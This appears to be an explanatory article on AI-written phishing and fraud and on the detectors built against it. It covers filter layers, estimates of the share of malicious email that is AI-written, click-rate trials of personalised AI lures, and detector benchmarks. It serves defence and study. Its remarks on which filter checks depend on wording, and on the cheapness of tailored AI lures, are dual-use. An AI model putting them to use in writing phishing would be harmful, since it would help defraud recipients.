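# AI-Based Detectors Against AI-Written Phishing and Fraud

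## How email filters and fraud detectors work, and what language models changed

In phishing, an attacker poses as a bank, an employer or someone else the recipient trusts, and tries to obtain credentials, access or money. Attackers use email, text messages, phone calls and fake websites. Detectors score each message as malicious or harmless and act when the score passes a set level. Banks and payment companies run similar detectors on transactions.

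Criminals and defenders both now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Criminals use them to write the lure, the message that tries to get its reader to click, reply, disclose information or pay. Defenders use them to analyse incoming email and to sort the emails that users report. A lure counts as AI-written if a language model drafted or rewrote it. Plenty of legitimate office email is AI-written too, so a detector that only recognised AI-written text would be of little use against fraud.

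### One message, from sender to inbox

Large mail providers filter email in layers. Microsoft publishes a fairly full account of the layers in Defender for Office 365, its filter for business mail. Suppose an accounts clerk is about to receive an email from outside the company, apparently from a regular supplier, with an invoice attached.

The filter first checks the connection. It blocks mail from internet addresses and domains with a known bad record, and it slows any address that sends many messages in a short time. These checks rely on sender reputation, which Gmail also uses. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sending address, the domain, authentication and user feedback among Gmail's signals. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers now get past these early blocks fairly easily.

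Next comes sender authentication, which rests on three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks whether the sending server is on a list that the domain's owner has published.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a cryptographic signature that ties the message to a domain.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) checks that the domain behind an SPF or DKIM pass matches the one in the visible "From" line, and carries the owner's request to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

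DMARC joined the formal standards track of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026). In the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) exclude lookalike domains, false display names and all analysis of content from its scope, and add that a pass does not make a message safe to deliver. Someone who owns a domain one letter away from the supplier's can still authenticate it. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, also reported that the vast majority of organisations did not enforce authentication, because it was hard to set up and often blocked legitimate mail.

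Microsoft's filter therefore runs further identity checks. It compares the sender's name and domain with those of people and companies an attacker is likely to imitate, which catches substituted characters. It also learns who normally writes to whom, and looks for senders posing as one of the clerk's usual correspondents.

The filter then examines the contents. Antivirus software checks attachments against known malware, and the filter opens them in a sandbox, an isolated machine where they can do no damage, to see what they do. It also compares links with lists of malicious addresses and opens suspicious links in a sandbox. Some machine-learning models score the header, body and links together, while others analyze the body's structure and word frequencies. Microsoft's current product page also lists analysis by generative AI.

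Checks continue after delivery. The filter rewrites links so that it can check them again when the clerk clicks. If later evidence shows that the message was malicious, post-delivery removal takes it out of every mailbox it reached. Some of that evidence comes from users who press the report button.

Of these layers, only text classification and the review of reported messages, by a person or a model, directly examine wording. Rewriting every sentence would not change the results of checks on reputation, authentication, links, attachments, or the history between sender and recipient. Post-delivery removal depends on wording only to the extent that the evidence behind it does. Better prose therefore directly helps an attacker evade text classification and persuade the human reader, but how much that matters depends on what else the message contains.

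### What each kind of malicious email leaves to find

Cidon and colleagues, most of them at the email-security company Barracuda Networks, sort the evidence that filters look for into two types. Malicious attributes include an infected attachment, a link to a compromised site or a sender with a poor reputation. Volumetric attributes appear when hundreds of recipients or more get emails with the same text, sender or link.

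Spam is unsolicited bulk mail that mostly sells things. Mass phishing is also sent in bulk, and it usually includes a malicious link or file. Spear phishing is tailored to its recipient, so it is not sent in bulk. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, points out that developers train spam filters to detect bulk delivery, which makes one-off messages harder to classify. In its example, attackers emailed human-resources staff at the security company RSA a spreadsheet that posed as a recruitment plan and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. At least one person opened it, and the attackers got deep into the company's network. That email still contained a malicious file, however, which a sandbox could have opened and tested.

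In business email compromise (BEC), an attacker poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment or data. In a random sample of 3,000 such attacks, Cidon and colleagues found that about 47% asked for a wire transfer, 40% asked the recipient to click a link, and 12% only tried to start a conversation, typically by asking whether the recipient was free for something urgent. About 60% contained no link. Attackers most often impersonated the chief executive (43% of impersonated senders in a smaller sample), but more than half of the recipients were neither executives nor in finance or human resources, so protecting only people in those roles would miss most of the targets. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put BEC losses at $3 billion in 2025, second only to losses from investment fraud.

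In a plain-text request, the remaining sign of fraud is a mismatch between the message and the relationship it claims. BEC-Guard, the detector that Cidon and colleagues built, looks for this mismatch in two steps. A first classifier examines only the header. It checks whether the name belongs to an employee who doesn't normally use that address, and whether the reply address differs from the sender's. These signs are not enough alone, because people do write to colleagues from private accounts, and services such as LinkedIn and Salesforce legitimately send mail in an employee's name. A second classifier therefore examines the body, but only of messages that the first has marked as impersonation. For emails without links, it compares the words with those in emails that people have already labelled, giving more weight to unusual words.

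The header check comes first, so a perfectly written request from the wrong address still fails. The researchers also chose not to rely heavily on oddities of style, because BEC attackers were already taking great care in 2019 to make their emails look legitimate. However, the design only covers outsiders who pretend to be employees. An attacker who has taken over a real employee's account sends from the right address, with a real history behind it, so detection depends much more on the wording.

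### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A detector's raw output is a score. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks, quarantines or warns, and each decision then has one of four outcomes. Suppose 10,000 emails arrive, 100 of them attacks, and the counts come out like this:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | True positive: 90 | False negative: 10 |
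| **Harmless** | False positive: 99 | True negative: 9,801 |

If a detector scans 10,000 emails, 100 of them attacks, it might flag 90 of the attacks and 99 of the harmless emails. Its detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it catches, in this case 90%. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless emails it wrongly flags, in this case 1%. Its precision is the share of flagged emails that are attacks, in this case 90 of 189, a little under half. A vendor can quote whichever of these figures makes its detector look best. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all emails that are attacks, and it falls as attacks get rarer.

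Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate mail. Stripe, a payments company, gave figures for this trade-off in now-deprecated guidance for card issuers. Settings tuned to prevent fraud caught 25–30% of it, and 10–15% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. Settings tuned to approve payments caught only 10–15% of fraud, but 25–30% of the charges they flagged were fraudulent. Email filters usually need a high threshold, because losing an invoice or contract is expensive and the volume of legitimate mail is enormous. Cidon and colleagues aimed for one false positive in a million emails.

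### Scoring a payment

A payment-fraud detector has the same structure as an email filter but uses different evidence. When a shopper presses "purchase", Stripe's detector, Radar, evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of the transaction in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. These include whether the cardholder's name fits the email address and how many cards have come from the same internet address, since many cards may mean that someone is testing stolen ones. A neural network turns these characteristics into a score, which runs from 0 to 99 according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, a score of 65 marks elevated risk, and Radar blocks payments that score 75 or higher. A business can also set rules that allow a payment, send it to a person for review or ask the buyer for extra authentication.

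In card networks, one company can score a transaction while another decides what to do about it. Visa produces a score in about a millisecond and sends it to the cardholder's bank, which approves the transaction, declines it or contacts the customer.

When a fraud detector blocks a payment, its operator can't find out whether the payment was fraudulent. Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform and to collect data for future models.

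None of these systems needs access to the lure, so good prose doesn't help an attacker get past them, and they are a useful second line of defence. Authorised payment scams, in which the genuine account holder is deceived into making the payment, are harder to detect because the card, device and location may all be the right ones.

### What language models changed

The most obvious gain for attackers is fluent text in almost any language. Sivaneswaran, Hewage and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic literature review of large language models in phishing attack generation*, examined 36 studies published between January 2023 and April 2025. They conclude that language models make lures faster to write, help inexperienced people produce convincing ones, support campaigns in several languages and can automate much of the related work. Most of the studies used datasets that the researchers had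 assembled or generated themselves, so they are better evidence of what the models can write than of what criminals send.

A language model can also easily produce many variants of an email. A filter that recognises identical or very similar emails loses that signal when every copy differs, according to *Analysis and prevention of AI-based phishing email attacks* (2024). *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from real malicious emails that attackers use models to polish their text and to generate several versions of one message.

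Language models have also made it easier to tailor messages to each victim. Spear phishing used to be rare because each victim took time. Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, as quoted in PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often*, estimates that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable by extending targeted attacks to thousands of people. That projection comes from a company that sells email security, so the multiplier deserves little weight, but the mechanism is plausible. Attackers once had to choose between sending one text to many people, which volume filters caught, and sending personal messages to a few. They still need a sending account, and usually a link, a file or a bank account to receive the money.

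Language models let defenders classify a message by what it asks for. A language model can recognise a request to change a supplier's bank details even without the terms that a word-frequency model has learned to associate with fraud. In December 2024, Google reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that a model it had trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam in Gmail than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day.

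The larger practical change may be in how user reports are sorted. Microsoft says most reports are false alarms, yet analysts had to check each one by hand to find the few real threats. Its triage agent, a language model with access to sandboxes and threat data, now assesses the intent of each reported email, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. Analysts can correct the verdict and have the agent apply the correction to similar cases. Microsoft says the agent closes the reports it classifies as false alarms and leaves the real threats open for a person. This saves the most labour where most reports are harmless, but if the agent misclassifies a real attack as a false alarm, the report is closed, quite possibly before any analyst has looked at it.

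### What "keeping pace" means

With better tools on both sides, the comparison needs a fixed yardstick. Defenders keep pace if the harm that gets through, for a given false-positive rate and a given cost, does not grow as attackers improve. In rough form:

harm getting through = attacks sent × (1 − detection rate) × average loss per missed attack

The last term, the average loss per missed attack, includes the many missed lures that fool nobody. Language models could increase every part of the loss by making lures cheaper to write, which raises the number of attacks, by producing variants that detectors miss more often, and by making the text more persuasive, which raises the average loss per miss. Even if the detection rate stays the same, more attacks mean more misses. At a 99% detection rate, 10,000 of a million attacks reach people's inboxes, and 30,000 of three million do. The detector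 would have to catch about 99.7% of the three million to bring the number back to 10,000.

The two conditions are needed because any filter can stop more fraud by blocking more mail, and any company can stop more by hiring more reviewers. A company that held losses level by quarantining a tenth of all genuine invoices, or by tripling its review staff every year, would be falling behind.

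## Finding out what attackers send and how often people fall for it

Nobody outside a criminal group can see how it wrote a particular email. The email doesn't record which tools its author used, and many people write in the flat, formal style that readers now associate with ChatGPT. Anyone estimating how much malicious email is AI-written therefore has to infer it, and published estimates for 2025 range from under 5% to over 80%.

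Researchers can more easily study whether AI-written lures work better, because they can send some and count the clicks. Those results vary widely too, mostly because the trials compared different things.

### Estimating authorship without knowing the author

Hao and colleagues, a team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda, made the most careful estimate. They had hundreds of thousands of spam and other malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025, and no way to check who or what wrote any of them. To get round this they relied on a date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and hardly any criminal would have used a language model before then, so they treated every earlier email as human-written. The method then works like this:

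1. Take three existing techniques for recognising AI-written text.
2. Run each on the emails from before ChatGPT. Anything it flags there is a mistake, which gives its false-positive rate on this kind of mail.
3. Generate a varied set of emails with language models and run each technique on those, to see how many it catches.
4. Run each technique on the later emails, month by month, and see how far the flagged share rises above the old level.

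The arithmetic behind estimates of this kind is short. Let *p* be the share of a month's emails that are AI-written, *t* the share of AI-written emails that the technique catches, and *b* the share of human-written emails that it wrongly flags. Then

flagged share = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

and therefore

*p* = (flagged share − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

In an invented example, a technique flags 1% of the old emails, 80% of the emails known to be AI-written and 41% of the emails from some later month. Then *p* is 0.40 / 0.79, or about 51%. The least reliable input is *t*, because criminals may use different models from the researchers or edit the output more. An analyst who distrusts *t* can report only the rise above the old level, here 40 percentage points. This is a minimum estimate of the AI-written share, because it counts every AI-written email the technique missed as human-written.

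Using the most precise of their three techniques, Hao and colleagues also estimated that at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of BEC was AI-written in April 2025. All three techniques showed a steady rise in the AI-written share after ChatGPT's release.

The estimate assumes that *b* stayed the same after 2022. If human spammers moved on to new scams, or began to copy phrases from AI-written mail, the techniques would count some of that change as AI writing. The three techniques agree on the direction, which is reassuring, but they could share a weakness.

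Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI*, the company's account of the study, links the slower growth of AI use in BEC to the precision of those attacks. An attacker who sends only a few short requests gains little from having AI write them. Short emails also give a detector less text to analyze, so the 14% figure for BEC may be a larger underestimate than the 51% figure for spam.

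The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human-written ones, but they conveyed about as much urgency. The researchers concluded that attackers were mainly polishing their English and keeping their old tactics. They compared the reworded copies of single messages to A/B testing, where a marketer tries several versions and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. That may be right, but an attacker who only wanted to get past filters for identical text would produce the same reworded copies.

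*AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) quotes Hao as saying that better writing makes spam harder to detect. The study can't show that, because it included only emails that Barracuda had detected.

That limit also affects the percentages. If AI-written attacks get past filters more often than human-written ones, they are under-represented among the attacks caught. Suppose Barracuda caught every human-written BEC email but only half of the AI-written ones. A true AI-written share of 25% would appear in its data as 14%. If AI-written attacks were easier to catch, the data would overstate their share. We can't tell which is the case from the data, which exclude the emails that got past the filter and did the damage.

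### Why other published shares differ so much

KnowBe4 (2025), which sells security training and email filtering, announced in March 2025 that 82.6% of the phishing emails it had analysed "exhibited some use of AI". A year later, KnowBe4 (2026) announced that 86% of phishing attacks over the previous six months were "AI driven".

Neither announcement defines its phrase. "Some use of AI" could cover the wording of the email, the code of a fake login page, an image, or automated research on the victim. The 2025 announcement also describes 76.4% of phishing campaigns as polymorphic, meaning that details vary from copy to copy, and attributes the variation to AI. A simple script can vary subject lines and sender names, so variation alone is weak evidence that a language model was used. If KnowBe4 counted variation as a sign of AI, polymorphic campaigns could account for most of the 82.6%.

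Examining wording alone also probably couldn't produce the 82.6% figure. In October 2023 Egress, an email-security company that KnowBe4 has since bought, calculated that AI-text detectors would work unreliably or not at all on 71.4% of phishing emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Generated Phishing Emails Almost Impossible to Detect, Report Finds*. The emails were too short, with almost 45% below the 250 characters that many detectors need and another 26.5% below 500. Some phishing emails contain no text at all. KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2026) describes a group that makes the entire email a clickable image.

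The training company Hoxhunt got a very different result. Its *Phishing Trends Report* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) put the AI-generated share of attacks on its four million users at under 5% in each of the first eleven months of 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. Hoxhunt's analysts examined samples of phishing that got past email filters and that users then reported. They looked for visible signs such as emojis, rounded buttons and polished grammar, and for traces in the HTML, the code that lays out an email or web page. Language models tend to leave tidy descriptive comments in HTML that the recipient never sees.

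Those signs appear mostly in designed emails with buttons and logos. An attacker who used a model to tidy three sentences of plain text would leave few of them, so Hoxhunt's method probably undercounts AI in BEC and other short messages. Rounded buttons and emojis are also common in legitimate marketing templates, and the report's description of its method refers to emails "possibly" made with generative AI.

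The December jump looks more like a few large campaigns starting than a general change in criminals' habits. Baker and Cartier describe mass mailings from generic templates, with the same highlighted boxes and buttons whichever company they impersonated. One popular phishing kit, a ready-made package of emails and fake pages, could change the monthly share substantially. The November sample was also smaller than the later ones, although its 4% was in line with the earlier months.

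| Source | Emails examined | What counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam detected by Barracuda, April 2025 | Wording, calibrated on mail from before ChatGPT | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | BEC detected by Barracuda, April 2025 | Wording, calibrated in the same way | At least 14% |
| KnowBe4 | Phishing analysed by KnowBe4, announced March 2025 | "Some use of AI" | 82.6% |
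| KnowBe4 | Phishing attacks over six months, announced 2026 | "AI driven" | 86% |
| Baker and Cartier | User-reported phishing that passed filters, January to November 2025 | Design, wording and HTML traces | Under 5% a month |
| Baker and Cartier | The same, December 2025 | Design, wording and HTML traces | 56% |
| Baker and Cartier | The same, January 2026 | Design, wording and HTML traces | 40% |

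These figures could all be correct, because spam, BEC and phishing are different kinds of mail, and emails that a filter caught differ from those that got through. Only Hao and colleagues measured how often their technique wrongly flags human writing, so their estimate is the most reliable for wording. It is more than a year and a half old, and the trend was upward, so the AI-written share of spam is probably well above half by now.

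Others have since repeated the KnowBe4 figure in firmer terms. A 2025 survey of AI-written phishing, also titled *SoK* like the older survey of email security, says that 82% of phishing emails incorporate language models. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) reports that the software company Kaseya cited "industry research" with a figure of 83% to support its claim that criminals now generate malicious email with AI by default. That figure is presumably KnowBe4's rounded up, so it adds no new evidence.

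### AI-written does not mean malicious

Barracuda's *The email Turing test* (2024) points out that honest people have good reasons to write email with AI, such as avoiding embarrassing mistakes in a second language. How much a test for AI authorship would help a filter therefore depends on the AI-written share of attacks divided by the AI-written share of harmless email. Using the 14% figure for BEC, this ratio is 1 if 14% of ordinary business email is also AI-written, and knowing the authorship doesn't help the filter. If the figure for ordinary email is 28%, which is quite believable for an office in 2026, AI authorship halves the odds that a message is BEC. For spam, the 51% figure gives a ratio of about 3.6 if 14% of harmless email is AI-written, which is useful as one signal among many but far too weak to justify blocking a message.

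Specific traces of AI use can be more useful than general style. In *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting*, Wescott shows scam emails whose HTML still contains a model's replies to the attacker, including a note that it had removed some styling "as requested". Wescott, who works for Sublime Security, another email-security company, recommends using such traces to find suspicious mail and to support other evidence against an email. He expects them to disappear within weeks or months as attackers change their emails. Leftover placeholders such as "[Your Name]" are less reliable because honest senders also forget to fill them in.

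Wescott cites a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected in August 2025. Its attachment contained code that a language model had probably written to hide what the code did. Microsoft listed five signs of AI in the code, but it had caught the campaign through ordinary evidence, including a redirect and a message addressed to its own sender, with the real targets in blind copy.

There is also a theoretical limit on recognising AI text, which Sadasivan and colleagues proved and Wescott cites. It uses the total variation distance between human and AI text, written TV. This is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Detector quality, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, can't exceed

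1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a TV of 0.2, the best possible detector ranks an AI-written message as more likely to be AI than a human-written one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As models write more like people, TV shrinks and the limit falls towards 50%. Future versions of the prevalence estimate will therefore miss more and more AI-written mail. This matters much less for stopping fraud, because a request to send money to a new account is equally suspicious whether a person or a model wrote it.

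### What tailoring adds

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested AI-written lures on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. The researchers started with only email addresses. Software searched the web for each address, language models summarised what it found about the person, and another model wrote a tailored email, typically about a conference, a seminar or a possible collaboration.

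The search found public information on 4,010 people, of whom 3,310 got an AI-tailored email. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 by hand, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders, with five minutes for research and two for writing. The remaining 600, and all 3,731 people for whom the search found no public information, got one of two generic emails. One was a password-reset message that people had written for the university's security training, and the other was an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

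| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Generic, human-written | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, AI-written | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

(The 10.0% divides the clicks by emails sent. Dividing by emails delivered, as in the other rows, gives 10.4%.)

The AI-written and human-written generic emails did about equally well, so AI authorship alone didn't help the attacker. This is in some tension with Hao and colleagues' finding that criminals in real attacks mostly use models to polish their writing. But the human-written email in the trial was already competent, and a criminal with poor English would gain more from a model than the university's trainers could.

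Tailoring clearly raised click rates, but by less than the headline ratio of nearly three to one. Everyone in the tailored group had a public profile, while most people in the generic groups had none, and people with public profiles also clicked more on generic emails. The researchers had sent generic emails to those 600 people to check for this bias. Their click rates averaged about 6.8% for the AI-written email and 4.9% for the human-written one. The 10.4% rate for tailored emails is between one and a half and a little over two times as high. These averages are rough because they rest on a few dozen clicks. The emails also covered different subjects, so some of the difference may come from a conference invitation being more attractive than a staff survey.

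More information about a person did not make the AI's emails more effective. Click rates were 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium-length profiles and 6.3% for those with long ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models used long profiles less well, but their evidence for this is slight. Emails based on long profiles reused a median of 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% for the others. People with long public profiles may also be warier, or more used to invitations from strangers.

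The university required the researchers to brief everyone a week before the first emails, and the briefing linked to training material on spotting phishing. This probably lowered all the click rates. The emails also bypassed the university's spam filter by arrangement, so the trial measured only how people reacted.

Real attackers tailor their emails far less than the researchers did. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), language models judged 8.6% of real phishing emails from an industry archive to be personalised, compared with 75–92% of the emails the researchers generated from people's social media posts. These ratings show how tailored the emails look, not how many people would click. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalisation was already fairly common but often failed, leaving text such as "##victimdomain##" where a name should have been. Criminals could therefore still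 achieve much of the gain measured at Braunschweig.

### Whether AI matches an expert

At Braunschweig, the human expert did much better than the AI. The expert's 24.2% success rate comes from only 99 delivered emails, so it has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, but even the bottom of that range is well above the AI's rate.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, found that fully automated AI emails drew clicks at the same rate as emails by human experts. The study divided 101 volunteers at random among four kinds of email. The click rate was 12% for a control email adapted from ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct. The AI's research on the volunteers was accurate in 88% of cases.

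A tie between groups of about 25 people is weak evidence that their true click rates are equal. With groups that small, an observed click rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 72%. The researchers chose the number of volunteers to detect a large effect, and they found one between the control email and all the others.

The experts in the two trials also had different tasks. At Braunschweig, the human writer researched each recipient and had the same kind of information as the AI. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, the experts' email was only partly personalised, with details such as where someone studied, while the AI drew on the person's recent projects, interests and collaborators. The AI may have needed that extra detail to match better human writing. Heiding and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the best of 2024, whereas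 Czybik and colleagues used models they could run on their own machines.

The volunteers had also signed up for a study that promised "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers their university and field, so a message about research in that field would have seemed normal. The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered and had just been warned about phishing. These differences would explain most of the gap between 54% and 10%, and they make the lower figure the better guide to an ordinary workplace.

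*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier trial by Heiding and others with 112 participants, found click rates of 30–44% for AI-written emails and 69–79% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for persuasion. In the later trial, the AI-written emails matched the experts' emails. However, the AI's rate had risen only modestly, while the experts' rate had fallen a long way, which suggests that the different emails and participants mattered as much as better models in closing the gap.

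Hoxhunt ran a longer comparison on users of its training platform, between an AI agent and its red teams, people whose job is to imitate attackers. The AI's simulated phishing was 31% less effective than the humans' in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. These are relative differences between low click rates, which in 2023 were 2.9% for the AI and 4.2% for the humans. Hoxhunt sells training against AI phishing and improved its agent between rounds, so the results show what a motivated company can build, which may be more advanced than what most criminals use.

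Together, the trials suggest that by early 2025 a well-built AI system performed about as well as human professionals, and a cheap one did much worse. Models have improved a lot since then, so a repeat of the Braunschweig trial would probably find a smaller gap or none.

In a mass attack, an attacker would choose AI over the human expert because of cost, even though each AI email is less than half as effective. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of tailoring at about $0.03 per email and the budget for writing to all 3,310 people at $150. That bought 330 clicks, at less than 50 cents each. The human expert spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, or one for every 29 minutes of skilled work. The expert's time is worth the expense only when a single target is very valuable.

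Heiding and colleagues also modelled the economics. Microsoft's estimate of a fifty-fold gain in profit very probably comes from their work, so the two shouldn't count as separate sources.

### From a click to a loss

Both university trials ended when the recipient clicked the link. At Braunschweig the link led to a page about phishing, and in the trial by Heiding and colleagues it led to a survey. After the click, a criminal still needs the victim to type in a password, approve a login or open a file, and then has to turn that access into money before someone notices. People can become suspicious at any of these steps. Some of the people who clicked an invitation to a conference would have closed the page when it asked for their password.

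There is also no reason to expect the later steps of a fraud to rise in proportion to clicks. A tailored email might attract many curious people who leave at the login page, or it might create trust that lasts through the whole fraud. To find out, researchers would have to ask for credentials, which is harder to do ethically than counting clicks.

Most BEC emails contain no link, so click rates can't measure how often they succeed. The attacker needs a reply and then a payment, often after several messages. The Braunschweig results don't show how much AI helps with that.

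In one respect, though, click rates understate the danger. An attacker who wants to get into an organisation may need only one employee to click. If each of *n* recipients clicks with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

With 20 recipients, raising the click rate from 3.7% to 10% raises the chance that at least one person clicks from 53% to 88%. With 100 recipients, that chance is already 98% at the 3.7% rate, so an attacker who can get enough emails past a large organisation's filter hardly needs better writing.

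## Testing a detector on a fixed set of AI-written messages

The easiest way to estimate how many malicious messages get past a detector is a fixed test. Researchers collect malicious and harmless messages, label them, run the detector on all of them and count its errors. They choose the messages without regard to the detector and don't change them in response to its results.

Published scores range from little better than guessing to 100%. Some detectors are much better than others, but the choice of test messages also accounts for a lot of the range.

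### How a detector turns words into a verdict

A trained text classifier learns from emails that people have labelled. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical small one. It splits an email into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of 128 numbers. It processes the tokens forwards and backwards, so that each token's numbers reflect the tokens around it. Another layer gives extra weight to telling phrases such as "verify your account". The last layer outputs *p*, the estimated probability that the email is phishing.

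In training, software compares *p* with the email's label *y*, which is 1 for phishing and 0 for harmless, and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −[*y* × log(*p*) + (1 − *y*) × log(1 − *p*)]

For a phishing email, the penalty is about 0.05 if *p* is 0.95 and about 3 if *p* is 0.05, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. The software repeatedly adjusts the model's 4.5 million parameters to reduce the average penalty. Nobody specifies which words are suspicious, so the model can use any difference between the two sets of emails that lowers the penalty, including differences unrelated to fraud.

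A prompted language model needs no labelled emails for training. Its operator gives it an instruction and the email, and it generates an answer. In *JEV vs. LLMs*, Malik, Ahmad and Khalid (2026) asked language models for a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason, and a script read the label from the reply. The model generates its confidence as text, like the reason, so a confidence of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right 95% of the time. The operator has to check this on labelled emails before choosing a confidence threshold.

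A prompted model's score also depends on the wording of the prompt. In a preliminary test on 20 emails, Heiding and colleagues asked five models either what an email's intention was or how suspicious it was. The models caught more phishing when asked about suspicion. With that question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly, but Mistral's model wrongly flagged many of the harmless ones.

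### What the test set does to the score

Researchers rarely have permission to publish recent private email, so they tend to reuse old collections. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) used 2,500 harmless emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and 2,500 phishing emails from the Nazario collection, dated 2015 to 2024. More than a decade separates the two sets. A classifier could do very well on this test just by recognising one company's business email from around 2000.

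Such shortcuts stop working when the mail changes, a problem known as dataset shift. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) cites an experiment in which classifiers trained on the old collections lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on newly generated emails.

The information in each test record also limits a detector's score. Malik and colleagues used 1,500 records with no message text. Each record gave only the sender, the subject line, whether there was a link or attachment, an urgency score, a count of spelling mistakes and the length. The best of their four systems reached 79.7% accuracy. It caught 98% of the phishing but also flagged 290 of the 760 harmless emails, which gave it a precision of 71.4%. Those fields don't show what a message asks for, so the result isn't good evidence that 2026 models are bad at detecting phishing.

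A language model may also have been trained on the test emails, since public collections have been on the web for years and developers train models on web text. Toth and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on 3,000 public emails with results on 300 that volunteers had donated from their own inboxes. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B did noticeably worse on the private emails when given only the subject and body, while Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro did about equally well on both sets. Prior exposure is the likelier explanation for Qwen's result, because Gemini's accuracy should also have dropped if the private emails were harder.

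Some labels are also wrong. In the same test, Gemini classified all seven versions of one "phishing" email as legitimate once it had the sender, links and attachment names. The researchers checked and found that the email was a real inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Distinguishing spam from legitimate mail causes more problems. Given only the subject and body, Gemini labelled 4,930 spam emails as valid. A two-class test would count all of these as misses if it grouped spam with attacks, and as correct if it grouped spam with harmless mail.

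### One number for four outcomes

A detector can perform poorly and still have high accuracy, the share of all emails it classifies correctly, if few of the test emails are phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97.2% accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4 on English emails and 89.9% for GPT-4o. The published percentages fit a test with nine phishing emails and 170 harmless ones. A detector that never flagged anything would have scored 95.0% on that test, more than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o caught eight of the nine phishing emails.

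The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem by using all four outcomes. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's percentages correspond to 8 true positives, 4 false positives, 166 true negatives and 1 false negative, so

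MCC = (8 × 166 − 4 × 1) / √(12 × 9 × 170 × 167) = 1,324 / 1,751 ≈ 0.76

GPT-4o's MCC is about 0.50, because it flagged 17 harmless emails. The detector that flags nothing has an MCC of 0 by convention, because the formula divides zero by zero.

### Ten detectors on human and AI writing

*SoK*, a survey of AI-written phishing by Chen, Wu and colleagues, benchmarks ten detectors. Five come from academic research: XGBoost (which analyzes writing style), T5-Phishing, PiMRef, ScamLLM and SecureNet. The researchers call the other five industrial: Rspamd, SpamAssassin, SpamScanner, Phishing Email Agent and PhishingV3. That label is generous, because all five are publicly available software and none is the filter of a large mail provider.

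The researchers ran each detector as released, without further training. They used public datasets from the previous three years and left out any that a detector's developers had reported training on. Nine of the ten detectors had a lower MCC on the AI-written sets than on the human-written ones. The score of SecureNet, the best on human-written mail, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The exception was Phishing Email Agent, whose score rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor.

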